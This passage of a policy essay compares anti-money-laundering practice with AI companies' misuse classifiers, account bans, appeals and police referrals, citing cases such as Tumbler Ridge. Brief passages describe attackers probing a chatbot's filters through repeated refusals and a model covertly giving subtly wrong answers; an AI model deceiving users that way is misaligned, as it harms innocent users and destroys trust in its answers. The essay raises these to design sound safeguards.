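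Both studies show why a company should measure false positives separately for each large group of users, although neither tested a misuse classifier and today's models handle dialects much better. An overall rate of 0.1% could hide a rate of 2% for a group that makes up 1 in 50 users, with a rate of about 0.06% for everyone else.

### What an appeal can reveal

If just 1% of Anthropic's 11.4 million account bans in the first half of 2026 were mistakes, 114,000 accounts would have been wrongly banned. The share of appeals that succeed might seem a natural measure of how often the company is wrong.

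For the same 256 structuring petitions, the IRS would have granted 76% and the Justice Department granted 16%, largely because they were answering different questions. An AI company could see a similar gap in one set of appeals. Reviewers would uphold many bans if they asked whether the conversation matched a prohibited category, but overturn those same bans if they asked whether the person was trying to do harm.

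People who appeal bans are not representative of all banned users, because some innocent users will open an account with a competitor instead and some guilty ones will appeal anyway. To estimate its error rate, a company would have to review a random sample of all bans, including uncontested ones.

### Who pays for the mistake

Banks and AI companies make many of these errors because they bear much of the loss when they miss a criminal, while most of the loss from a false alarm falls on the customer. A bank can leave the customer's losses out of *C*, the loss from a false alarm, which lowers the earlier threshold for acting, *C* / (*C* + *H*).

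Suppose that closing an innocent customer's account costs the bank $200 in lost profit and the customer $5,000 in missed payments and lost business. The harm from missing a launderer, *H*, is $1 million. (These figures are invented.)

| Costs of a false alarm that the bank counts | *C* | Close the account when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | $200 | About 1 in 5,000 |
| Its own and the customer's | $5,200 | About 1 in 190 |

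A bank that ignores the customer's loss will therefore close accounts on about 26 times less evidence. If checking an account costs more than the bank earns from it, *C* is negative and the bank gains by closing the account, even if it is certain that the customer is innocent. That fits Treasury's finding that profitability drives de-risking. A small charity can't solve this problem by proving its honesty, because checking the proof costs the bank money.

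An AI company may lose even less by banning someone. A subscriber might bring in $20 a month, and a free user nothing, while one widely reported attack could lead to lawsuits and new laws. Competition discourages excessive caution to some extent, since people who are refused too often will go elsewhere. But a company has little commercial reason to worry about losing a small group of innocent users, such as a few hundred toxicologists.

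The incentives can also lead to too few alarms, as they did at U.S. Bank. An institution that wants to save money tends not to investigate carefully enough, and can then either ignore a suspicious customer or drop them.

### Remedies that AI companies could copy

The clearest success in banking came from requiring better evidence before taking a severe action. Civil seizures for structuring fell sharply once the IRS stopped treating the structuring of lawfully earned money as sufficient grounds for seizure, and banks could still report the same deposits. An AI company could likewise let a classifier withhold an answer based on a pattern, but require a person to find further evidence of harmful purpose before banning the account. If a user's questions about poisons looked alarming, the reviewer would read enough of the conversation to find out whether they were for a novel.

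The 2019 law also required the government to act quickly. A comparable rule for AI accounts would require the company to tell users promptly about a ban and restore access if it failed to confirm the ban within, say, 30 days of an appeal. In the most dangerous cases, the company could keep the riskiest functions blocked while it decided. It could also let the user download their files, which would have spared the San Francisco father much of his loss.

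When the IRS changed its policy, it went back to people it had already penalized. AI companies could revisit past bans more easily, because they can run an improved classifier on the records behind those bans and reopen the cases it no longer flags. But they would need to keep the records long enough to do this, which conflicts with deleting users' data quickly for privacy.

This would not have come to light in such detail without an outside auditor. TIGTA could demand case files, but it still faced significant delays and said the IRS had at first improperly withheld or redacted much of the information. An auditor of AI bans would need a similar right to choose a random sample of conversations and read them in strict confidence. It would also need to know users' languages and professions to check whether false alarms affect some groups more than others, but many users would rather not share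 that information with an AI company.

AI companies can explain their decisions more easily than banks can, because no law on suspicious activity reports prevents it. A company could tell a banned user which conversation led to the ban and which rule it seemed to break, without revealing how the classifier works. A determined attacker would learn something from that, but an attacker with many accounts can already learn by seeing which ones get banned, while an innocent user with one account has no other way to find out what went wrong.

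## Reporting users to the authorities

US banks must tell the government when they suspect a customer of laundering money, but AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether to tell the police when they suspect a user of planning violence. After a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026, politicians began to ask whether AI companies should have a duty like the banks'. Banks have filed suspicious activity reports (SARs) since the 1990s, so there is some evidence about the effects of such a duty.

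### What the law asks of a bank

A bank must report activity that it knows, suspects or has "reason to suspect" is illicit. Because of that last phrase, a bank can't excuse a failure to report by saying that nobody there was suspicious, if its own records should have made them so.

The usual 30-day deadline can extend to 60 days if the bank can't identify a suspect at first, according to FinCEN. If a scheme needs immediate attention, the bank must also telephone law enforcement.

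Anyone who willfully reveals that a suspicious activity report (SAR) exists can face up to five years in prison. Secrecy makes it harder for suspects to move the money or retaliate against bank staff, but it also prevents innocent customers from correcting reports they don't know about.

In return, federal law protects the bank from civil lawsuits over its reports. Appeals courts disagree about whether the bank must have a good-faith suspicion to be protected. The Eleventh Circuit has required one, while the First and Second Circuits have not.

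A willful failure to file can bring civil penalties or criminal charges. The largest penalties follow when a bank's whole monitoring program fails, as at U.S. Bank. TD Bank's penalty of October 2024 made up nearly all of the $1.3 billion that FinCEN imposed in fiscal 2025. A bank that reports an innocent customer in good faith pays no penalty, so an employee who is unsure has a good reason to file.

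### The "crying wolf" model

In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, a 2007 International Monetary Fund working paper, the economist Előd Takáts argues that heavy fines for missed laundering can make banks report so much that their reports lose value. The title refers to the fable of a boy who raises so many false alarms that the villagers ignore a real one.

A simplified version has four steps:

1. The bank examines a transaction and privately estimates the probability *p* that it is laundering.
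2. The bank decides whether to file a report, which costs it *c*.
3. If the bank doesn't report and the transaction is laundering, investigators discover this with probability *q* and fine the bank *F*.
4. Investigators see which transactions the bank reported, but not how suspicious it was of each one. They have time to examine only some of the reports.

Staying silent has an expected cost of *p* × *q* × *F*. Filing is cheaper for the bank when that exceeds *c*, so the rule is:

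**report when p > c / (qF)**

A larger fine lowers the probability at which the bank reports. Suppose a bank has 10,000 transactions. It thinks that 100 of them have a 50% chance of being laundering, 900 have a 5% chance and the other 9,000 have a 0.1% chance. Each report costs $100, investigators discover a tenth of missed laundering, and they can examine 100 reports, which they pick at random. (These figures are invented.)

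| Fine for a miss | Bank reports when *p* exceeds | Reports filed | Share that are laundering | Laundering found in 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 20% | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| $50,000 | 2% | 1,000 | 9.5% | About 10 |
| $2 million | 0.05% | 10,000 | 1% | About 1 |

With the largest fine, the bank reports everything, so investigators would do just as well picking transactions at random. A fine can also be too small. If it were $500, failing to report a transaction that was certain to be laundering would cost the bank only $50 on average, so it would never spend $100 on a report.

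Takáts suggests lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for each report. In the example, a $900 fee would raise the cost of a report to $1,000. With a $50,000 fine, the bank would then report only when *p* exceeded 20%, as it did with the smallest fine in the table.

Real banks don't always overreport. U.S. Bank capped its alerts and hoped its regulator wouldn't notice, which in the model means it thought *q* was low. Real reports also give investigators more information than the model allows, since each SAR has a narrative in which the bank can explain how worried it is.

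### What investigators do with the reports

Filings have kept growing since the model appeared. According to FinCEN, US institutions filed 4.3 million SARs in fiscal 2022 and 4.8 million in fiscal 2025, a rise of about 12%. The model would predict this if institutions had come to fear penalties more, but more fraud would also increase filings.

Investigators use suspicious activity reports (SARs) to discover new crimes and to look up people they already suspect. Excess reports interfere much more with the first use, because investigators have to find the few good leads among a growing number of reports. An investigator who already has a suspect can search for the name, even if there are millions of reports about other people.

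The IRS's figures for fiscal 2025 fit this distinction. Filings started only 11.7% of its new criminal investigations, but in 88.6% the main subject was connected to a filing. Investigators with access to the data searched it more than 63.9 million times that year, mostly through federal agencies' own systems.

The 88.6% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a connection doesn't mean that the filing helped. In 66.8% of the investigations, the main subject had a currency transaction report (CTR), which a restaurant owner could have just from depositing the week's cash. Readers could judge whether a filing is informative only if FinCEN published how often similar people who were never investigated have one. If 80% of them did, the filings would barely distinguish suspects from anyone else.

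Most currency transaction reports (CTRs) go unread. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement agencies had used FinCEN's search portal to access about 5.4% of the CTRs filed from 2014 through 2023. Some agencies also have copies in their own systems, so the total share accessed is probably higher. But in 2023, agencies accessed less than 3% of the decade's reports through either the portal or their own systems.

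This problem differs from crying wolf because banks don't decide which CTRs to file. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. GAO calculated that an adjusted threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and would have cut the number of CTRs by at least 90% in every year since 2014. GAO recommended that FinCEN reduce the number of unused reports, and FinCEN agreed.

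### Two readings of the same figures

FinCEN presents its data as evidence that the system works. In its survey of about 1,400 search portal users, 91% of those who query the data found it valuable for detecting and deterring illicit activity. FinCEN warns in a footnote that the low response rate may limit the survey's usefulness. The FBI reported arresting 5,957 people connected to filings in fiscal 2025.

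*28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, uses the same data to argue for ending the Bank Secrecy Act. Anthony writes that institutions filed 28.7 million reports of all kinds, at an estimated cost of $59 billion a year, and that the reports started only about 275 criminal investigations.

Some of these numbers don't match FinCEN's text. Anthony says SARs initiated 11.7% of IRS investigations and CTRs initiated 9.2%. In FinCEN's report, 11.7% is the share of investigations that began with any filing under the Act. Of those, 89.3% began with a SAR and 9.2% with a CTR, or about 10.4% and 1.1% of all investigations.

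The 275 is also an estimate. The IRS had not yet published its total for 2025, so Anthony used an average of earlier years, 2,631 investigations. About 275 of those began with SARs. Including investigations that began with other filings raises the figure to about 308.

Correcting these errors hardly weakens Anthony's case, since 308 is still tiny beside 28.7 million. The comparison itself is more questionable, because more than 21 million of the reports were CTRs, which banks file automatically, and the 275 investigations come from a single agency. It also counts only investigations that began with a report, which leaves out reports that helped with existing ones.

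Anthony replies that if filings mostly help investigators who have already noticed a crime, those investigators could get a warrant for the bank records instead, and the government would not need to collect reports on millions of people in advance.

FinCEN already runs a similar system, though without warrants. Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, it can ask financial institutions whether they hold accounts for people whom investigators reasonably suspect of money laundering or terrorism. In fiscal 2025 it sent 1,065 requests about 6,883 subjects and got 64,259 positive responses. Such requests could replace many searches for known suspects, but not the reports that started investigations, and they might not recover details that bank staff noticed years earlier but never recorded.

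### Making it easier not to file

In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators removed some of the paperwork that encourages filing. They said that no rule requires a bank to document a decision not to file a SAR, and that a short statement will usually be enough if a bank chooses to document one.

They also said that a bank need not do a separate review after each SAR to see whether the suspicious activity has continued. In 2000, FinCEN had suggested reporting continuing activity at least every 90 days, and people had come to treat this as a requirement.

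Paperwork for decisions not to file slightly discourages analysts from clearing customers. If justifying a decision to close a case takes as long as reporting it, reporting is the safer choice. The new answers should therefore reduce defensive filing a little, but they don't change the law or the penalties for missing a launderer.

The April 2026 proposal to focus compliance programs on results could do more to discourage banks from reporting people they barely suspect, if examiners judged banks by whether their reports were useful instead of by whether they missed any. It would also give FinCEN a larger role in supervising banks. Public comments closed on June 9, 2026, and banks have to follow the existing program rules until a final version takes effect.

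### The banned account in Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June and had not told the police.

Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to a Canadian minister (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that software detected the account and human reviewers then considered whether to ban it and whether to refer it to law enforcement. The reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning", OpenAI's threshold for a referral.

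The Next Web (2026) reports that about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the conversations, which described scenarios involving gun violence, and that some recommended contacting the Canadian police. The company's leadership decided against it. According to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), OpenAI's stated reason was that "over-enforcement" could harm young people, for example if police arrived at their door unannounced.

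The ban had little effect because the attacker opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released the attacker's name. OpenAI then gave that account to investigators. A bank that suspects a customer has to report them whether or not it closes the account, so someone outside the bank has a record even if the customer goes elsewhere.

By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria with advice from experts in mental health, behavior and law enforcement. It no longer expects a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before it refers the account. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if the company discovered it today. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

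O'Leary dates the work on the new criteria to "several months ago", which would be after the ban but possibly before the attack. The letter contains nothing about reviewing old bans under those criteria. Such a review might have brought the account to police attention in time, and would have taken much less work than monitoring every new conversation.

To judge whether the old threshold was too high, we would need to know how many other accounts looked equally alarming in June 2025 but belonged to people who never hurt anyone. If there were five, OpenAI made a terrible mistake, but if there were 50,000, the police could not have investigated them all carefully, and the officers who received the report on this one might have dismissed it.

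British Columbia has since sued OpenAI in California, and the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to hand over the attacker's chat history, according to Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. Sharma also wants a change to Canada's Criminal Code, according to iNFOnews.ca's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (2026).

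### Referrals since then

OpenAI disclosed that it made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo points out that it gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say how many referrals had led to arrests or charges. OpenAI has promised a report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including particular statistics.

A referral can lead to detention before any trial, as it did in one case that OpenAI cited. A farmer in Brazil had allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI informed the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is innocent and that OpenAI gave investigators only what he wrote, without ChatGPT's answers.

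If the lawyer is right that the answers are missing, the gap is serious, because a sentence about killing someone means something different in reply to a request for the next chapter of a crime story than in reply to a question about the user's family. Banks similarly have to explain the activity in a SAR's narrative, because investigators would otherwise have to guess what a list of transfers meant.

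Anthropic has also reported users to the authorities. On September 26, 2026, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and a human review team reported them. Deputies arrested her at home, and prosecutors filed a felony charge on September 30 (Constantin, 2026, *‘You are never truly anonymous’*).

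The sheriff said the woman later explained that she used AI like a diary. The Florida law she is charged under covers threats in a form that another person may view. Most people would not expect anyone to read their diary, but Anthropic's reviewers can read flagged chats, so a court may have to decide what a user should have expected. Deputies could hardly ignore a message about attacking their office followed by one about a new gun.

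### What each company says about its threshold

OpenAI says it reports users whose conversations show "an imminent and credible risk" to other people. Anthropic's privacy policy, as quoted by Constantin, allows the company to share personal data when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property".

OpenAI says when it will report someone, while Anthropic says when it may. Anthropic's wording is also broader, because it covers danger to property and doesn't require the danger to be imminent. Even after reading both policies, a user can't predict what either company would do with a particular conversation. Bank customers similarly can't be sure what counts as "suspicious", but regulators at least publish long lists of examples.

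### What the law requires of AI companies

The US Stored Communications Act generally bars online providers from giving the contents of users' messages to the government without legal process. A provider may disclose them, but doesn't have to, if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. Courts have not settled how the Act applies to conversations with a chatbot.

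Police can also ask for data in an emergency. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists ten such requests in the second half of 2025, and the company disclosed data in response to one. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026.

The rules on child sexual abuse are much stricter. A US provider that learns of apparent abuse material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that passes reports to the police. A large provider that deliberately and repeatedly fails to do so can be fined up to $1 million. The law does not require providers to look for the material, although many do.

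| | Suspected laundering at a US bank | Child abuse material on a US online service | Planned violence in a US chatbot conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal duty to report | Yes | Yes, once the provider knows | No general duty |
| Federal duty to look | Yes | No | No |
| Who receives the report | FinCEN | NCMEC | Whichever agency the company chooses |
| Recent volume | 4.8 million SARs in fiscal 2025, from all institutions | 126,597 reports from OpenAI, January–June 2026 | Over 200 referrals by OpenAI, July–September 2026 |

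OpenAI files roughly 300 times as many child abuse reports per month as referrals to law enforcement, partly because of the legal duty. Software can also match a known abuse image with near certainty, whereas a reviewer has to infer a plan for violence. Abuse material may also be more common.

Congress has considered requiring SARs for online speech before. Senators Joe Manchin and John Cornyn introduced the See Something, Say Something Online Act in 2020 and again in 2021, but it did not pass. It would have required online services to file "suspicious transmission activity reports" on posts and private messages that assisted serious crimes. Like banks' SARs, the reports would have been due within 30 days and kept secret. A service that failed to report could have lost its legal protection from liability for users' content.

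Canada's current bill, the Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (Bill C-34, 2026), is milder. It would require the operator of a large chatbot service to tell a new regulator what criteria it uses, if any, to decide when to notify police that someone may kill or seriously injure another person. The operator would also have to report how many notifications it made, to which agencies and in what circumstances. The public would see the criteria and generally the numbers, but not the circumstances.

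The bill would not itself require a company to call the police. If a user expressed an intention to kill someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff. The government could add measures for these situations by regulation, possibly including a duty to report. On December 5, 2026, a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left, with amendments to follow in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

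Even requiring companies to disclose their criteria for reporting users worries some critics. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that companies will feel encouraged to report sensitive chats, and that police could then read conversations they would otherwise need a judge's permission to see. That seems plausible, since a company that had published a count of zero reports would look bad after the next attack.

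### When a private search becomes a government search

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private companies, so OpenAI can scan conversations under its own rules and report what it finds without a warrant. If the government orders the scan, a court may treat the company as the government's agent, and the search may then need a warrant.

The Fourth Amendment can apply to a private company's search even if the government didn't order it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Amendment to drug tests that federal rules allowed but didn't require private railroads to carry out, because the government had strongly encouraged the testing. The Court upheld the tests as reasonable, but a program that scans everyone's private conversations for evidence of crime would be harder to defend.

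Courts have given less protection to bank records than to what people write to each other. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that customers have no protected privacy interest in their bank's records of their transactions. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the government needs a warrant to make a provider hand over the contents of emails. A conversation with a chatbot about a marriage or an illness seems closer to an email than to a bank record.

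This leaves legislators with an awkward choice. They could copy the child abuse law and require companies to report only the dangers they know about, but a company could then reduce its legal risk by looking less, and it would miss dangerous users. Or they could require companies to look, as banks must, and risk having courts throw out the evidence when a dangerous user comes to trial.

### What companies may tell each other

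Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act also lets registered institutions share information about customers with one another to identify money laundering or terrorist activity, and protects them from lawsuits for doing so. A bank that receives money from an unfamiliar company can ask the sending bank what it knows about that company.

More than 7,200 institutions had registered by fiscal 2025, and FinCEN counted over 65,480 SARs that mentioned this kind of sharing, only about 1.4% of all SARs. Sharing is voluntary, and a bank that answers another bank's questions does work that benefits the other bank.

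AI companies have no obvious equivalent for users who may be planning violence. They publish reports on influence campaigns and hacking groups, and leading developers share information about threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But a company would not normally learn through these channels that another had just banned a particular person for describing gun attacks.

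A legal protection like section 314(b) would make such warnings easier to share, and they could help when a banned user moves to a competitor. But they could also turn one company's mistake into a ban everywhere. The second company might treat the first company's warning and a mild alert from its own classifier as two independent signs, even if both came from the same unfinished novel.

Banks face the same danger, and the law limits what they can do with shared information. A bank may use it to decide whether to file a SAR or keep an account, but not, for example, for marketing. A rule for AI companies could go further and forbid banning a user based only on another company's warning, so the second company would have to find evidence in its own records.

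### Should AI companies have a duty to report?

Supporters of a duty to report can cite Tumbler Ridge, where a few OpenAI executives made a decision that affected a whole town and nobody outside the company knew about it. Owen and Hayes think OpenAI's worry about sending police to young people's homes was "not entirely unreasonable", but argue that one company should not make that decision alone. A law could set the threshold for reporting after public debate and apply it to every company, so that none would lose customers for being the only one that reports.

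A law could also give companies the protection from lawsuits that banks have, and require them to send all their reports to one office. Somebody who describes an attack to one chatbot and asks another about a building might look harmless to both companies. A central office could connect the two conversations, as FinCEN's database connects reports from different banks.

But Owen and Hayes themselves oppose putting reporting first. They argue that this approach would make companies monitor and disclose private conversations on a huge scale, and that it applies only once harm is imminent. They would rather have a regulator examine how companies design their chatbots and assess risks.

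The crying-wolf problem would probably be worse for AI companies than for banks. Suppose a service has 500 million users, of whom 500 will attempt a serious attack in the next year. The company's software and reviewers together identify 80% of them and wrongly identify 1 in 100,000 of the others. Now suppose that a new law imposes heavy fines for missing an attacker, and the company lowers its threshold. (All these figures are invented, and the accuracy is far better than anyone should expect.)

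| | Attackers reported | Innocent people reported | Share of reports that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fines | 400 | 5,000 | 7.4% |
| After the fines | 450 | 50,000 | 0.9% |

The police would hear about 50 more attackers and 45,000 more innocent people, or 900 innocent people for each extra attacker. Some people would accept that to prevent a massacre. But the police would have to investigate nine times as many reports with the same number of officers, so they could easily miss more than 50 of the original 400 attackers.

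Banks' reports keep some of their value even if nobody reads them at first, because an investigator may search for the name years later. A warning about an attack next week is nearly useless if nobody reads it until after the attack. The government could store reports about AI users in case they became relevant, but it would then have a searchable collection of people's worst thoughts, mostly from people who never intended to act.

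A false report of violence is also likely to do more harm than a false report of money laundering, because police who take a threat seriously have to visit someone, while a wrongly reported bank customer often never finds out. If people learn that chatbots report them, those with violent thoughts may stop discussing those thoughts, including people a chatbot might have persuaded to get help.

These objections are strongest against a broad duty to report with fines for each missed case. A narrower law could require a report only when a company's own reviewers had concluded that someone's life was in immediate danger. OpenAI says it already notifies the police in such cases, so the law would mainly affect less careful companies. It would not have covered the Tumbler Ridge account, because OpenAI decided under its old criteria that the danger wasn't imminent.

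The penalties could also follow the practice of bank examiners, who are supposed to judge a bank's process more than its individual decisions. A regulator could check a random sample of cases that an AI company chose not to refer, including older cases in which it had banned the user, and fine the company for having too few reviewers or ignoring its own criteria.

For any of this to work, the police would have to tell companies what became of their referrals, which governments have rarely done for banks. OpenAI can't learn whether its threshold is right unless someone tells it which of its 200 referrals involved dangerous people. Canada's bill would require companies to report how many people they refer, but judging companies by that number alone could reward them for referring more people, whether or not those people were dangerous.

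## Where the comparison with money laundering fails

Lawmakers built the anti-money-laundering system around money that criminals have already made and need to move through regulated banks. Someone who misuses a language model usually wants it to provide information or do a task, often for a crime that hasn't happened yet. Some of the banks' methods therefore work poorly for AI companies, though AI companies can do several things that banks can't.

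### Following money and losing track of knowledge

When the drug dealer's restaurant pays a consulting company $50,000, banks record that the restaurant's balance fell and the company's rose by that amount. Layering makes the trail longer, but an investigator with access to every account could follow the money from one to the next and ask where any missing part had gone.

A chatbot that explains something dangerous can explain it again to the next person. The user can remember the explanation, send it to ten friends or combine it with a chapter from a library book, but the company has no record of what happens after the chatbot answers.

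The 9/11 Commission's *Combating Terrorist Financing in the United States* shows how payment records can help investigators find suspects. The US government had reason to believe that two of the future hijackers were al Qaeda operatives. Both had accounts in their own names at small New Jersey banks and used them until the day before the attacks, partly to pay for hotel rooms. One bought tickets for the hijacked flight with a debit card on August 27. The FBI could have found them if it had learned of the accounts in August and received the records fast enough. A chatbot's logs might have shown what the two men were asking about, but probably not where they were staying.

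An AI company also can't assume that users know only what its model has told them. TurnGate, the monitor that tries to block the answer that would complete a harmful capability, counts only what it can read, so it would act too late if the user had found half the information elsewhere. Capability, unlike money, also has no unit for adding it up. A company would do better to ask how much an answer would help someone who already knows everything that is easy to find.

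This difference shrinks when a model works as an agent. An agent that breaks into a network leaves a record of commands, times and targets, and the stolen files have to be sent somewhere. Monitoring what agents do is therefore closer to a bank's work than monitoring what users ask is.

### Deciding before the answer goes out

A US bank normally reports a suspicious payment after it has gone through, but British law allows a pause first. According to Willkie, someone who suspects money laundering can ask the National Crime Agency for consent before carrying out a transaction. If the agency doesn't respond within seven working days, the person can treat that as consent. The agency can also refuse consent for 31 days, and a court can extend that period.

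A chatbot user expects a reply within seconds, so the software has to decide whether to answer using only the conversation and whatever the company already knows about the account. The company can still answer an innocent user it wrongly refused, but it can't take back an answer it gave to a dangerous one. This favors withholding the most dangerous answers and reviewing the case afterward, at least when a delay does little harm. A delay would do a lot of harm to a network defender in the middle of an attack, or to a parent whose child has just swallowed something.

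In practice, governments rarely recover criminal money either. FATF (2025) cites figures suggesting that they confiscate a very low percentage of criminal assets, and its own assessments rate more than 80% of jurisdictions at low or moderate effectiveness in recovering them. After an illicit transfer, a bank's main advantage is that it still has a record of the transaction.

AI companies can also add a delay where users will tolerate one. Anthropic's security program already takes days or weeks to approve applicants. An agent working overnight could wait an hour for a person to approve a risky step.

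### What a refusal gives away

A bank customer whose deposits trigger an alert usually never finds out, but a chatbot user who gets a refusal knows immediately that something in the request caused it. An honest user can then explain, but a dishonest one can try again a minute later and, over many attempts, learn roughly what the filter detects. A launderer who tried this with a bank would get far less feedback, and the bank might already have reported the first attempt.

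A company should therefore design the filters that block answers to work even against people who have studied them, and monitor accounts separately. Users will notice a refusal, but the company doesn't have to tell them that a tenth refusal sent their account to a reviewer.

A model could hide its suspicions completely by giving a subtly wrong answer instead of refusing. That would be a bad idea, because some innocent chemists would get wrong answers and might act on them, and nobody could fully trust the model's other answers.

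Secrecy also matters less to an AI company than to a bank, because most refusals don't lead to a police investigation. Refusing can even give the company evidence it would not otherwise have, because it can see how the user responds. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of users with a harmful purpose respond to a refusal by disguising the same request, while 10% of innocent users do so out of annoyance. A disguised request would then multiply the odds of a harmful purpose by six.

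### Questions, stories and confessions

A transfer moves money whatever the customer is thinking, while a question changes nothing outside the conversation. People ask alarming questions because they are curious, writing a story, frightened or ashamed of something they have thought.

Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, writes that people often tell chatbots things they once told only a doctor, a lawyer or a diary, or kept to themselves. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) analyzed 825,000 interactions donated by 300 users and found that, over time, the users asked more about health and mental health and disclosed more personal information. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of 300 American ChatGPT users considered chatbot conversations sensitive.

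The legal scholar Neil Richards uses the term "intellectual privacy" for the freedom to read, think and talk in private. Without it, people may avoid subjects they have every right to explore. Lawyers call this a chilling effect, and it is hard to measure because it consists of things people didn't do.

Penney estimated it in *Chilling Effects* (2016) by counting monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects connected with terrorism, such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, from January 2012 to August 2014. In June 2013, news reports revealed the scale of internet surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Average monthly views fell from about 2.78 million before the revelations to 2.25 million afterward, a drop of about 19%, although reading the articles was legal.

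Wikipedia's traffic might have changed for other reasons, so Penney also used a regression that separates a sudden drop from a gradual trend. It showed an immediate fall of more than 30%. Two wars in Gaza had sent huge numbers of readers to the article on Hamas, and without that article the fall was just under 25%.

The evidence for a lasting effect is weaker. When the Hamas article was excluded, growth of about 41,000 views a month turned into a decline of about 26,000 a month, but when it was included, the trend didn't change significantly. Penney also had no true control group, because surveillance could affect everyone. But The Asian Age reports that views of a presumably safer group of articles, about US government security forces, fell much less, which makes an immediate chilling effect fairly convincing.

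Chatbot users may not react as strongly yet, because many don't know who can read their conversations. In the *Survey* by DuckDuckGo, which sells privacy products, only 25% of people realized that law enforcement can subpoena AI chats. A few well-publicized arrests could make more people aware of this.

The chilling effect could be dangerous if it stops people from confessing violent thoughts. After a California court ruled in the Tarasoff case that therapists must warn people whom their patients seriously threaten, other states adopted duties to warn at different times and in different forms. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) used these differences to estimate that mandatory duties raised the homicide rate by 5%, possibly because some patients avoided treatment that would have prevented violence. The result suggests that a rule meant to protect potential victims can put them at greater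 risk, but it comes from a single study comparing states' homicide rates and may not apply to chatbots.

AI companies should therefore be reluctant to act against an account because of subject matter alone. When a user admits to a frightening thought, the company should usually offer help first.

Some requests do resemble transfers, however, such as asking a model to write 500 personalized phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords. Someone who is only curious about phishing doesn't need those emails. Companies can give people a lot of freedom to ask how things work and be stricter about requests for something ready to use or for an agent to carry out the task.

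### Crimes that may never happen

Money laundering follows a crime that has already produced money. A bank may not know whether a café's extra cash came from selling drugs, but the facts are already settled, and an investigator may eventually discover them. A person who asks a chatbot about poisons may not have decided to do anything. If the company running the chatbot withholds the answer and nobody dies, it will never know whether it prevented a murder or refused to help a novelist with research.

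Banks have tried to detect future crimes too, with poor results. The 9/11 hijackers moved about $300,000 through US bank accounts over nearly two years. Their large deposits and small withdrawals were normal for foreign students. No financial institution filed a suspicious activity report on them, and according to the 9/11 Commission, "even with benefit of hindsight, none of them should have".

The FBI later drew up a profile from these accounts. The hijackers had arrived at banks in groups, listed their occupation as student, spent much of their income on flight schools and airfare, and received wire transfers from the United Arab Emirates. The profile might help a bank detect an identical plot, but the next one would probably look different. A group of the largest banks then worked with government investigators for two years on a general financial profile of terrorists, and concluded that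 they couldn't produce one. The commission warned that banks without good signs to look for might rely on religion, geography or ethnicity instead.

AI companies face the same difficulty with rare, catastrophic attacks, because they have very few completed attacks to learn from, while banks can draw typologies from many completed laundering schemes. AI companies are probably better off asking experts what an attack would require and restricting help with those steps than describing the kind of person who might attempt one. They also need leads from governments, which may know something about a user that doesn't appear in any conversation.

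But an AI company may see more than the hijackers' banks did. The hijackers never had to tell a teller what the money was for, whereas someone who wants a model's help with an attack has to reveal at least part of the task. Some people reveal much more, like the woman in Florida who allegedly told Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office.

The harm might never have happened, which is another reason to require more evidence for a ban or a police referral than for withholding an answer.

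### From spam to mass casualties

With money laundering, the amount is a rough guide to how serious a case is. Because launderers have to move large sums, banks can safely ignore many transactions below certain amounts. This doesn't work for terrorism. The 9/11 Commission puts the cost of the 1998 bombings of US embassies in East Africa, which killed more than 200 people, at an estimated $10,000.

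Harm from AI misuse ranges from a spam message to a weapon that could kill thousands, and the size of a request gives little indication of how severe the harm would be. Graver harm justifies acting on weaker evidence, so no single threshold can work for both spam and weapons. A filter that acted only when misuse was more likely than not might suit spam, but it would allow a request with a 5% chance of contributing to a biological attack. Lowering the threshold for all requests enough to stop that one would block many ordinary marketing emails.

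Companies therefore need separate thresholds for different harms, and one request can raise several concerns at once. Suppose a request has a 10% chance of helping a spammer and a 0.01% chance of helping someone build a weapon that would do a million times as much harm. The expected harm from the weapon is 1,000 times greater, so the company should base its response on the weapon risk.

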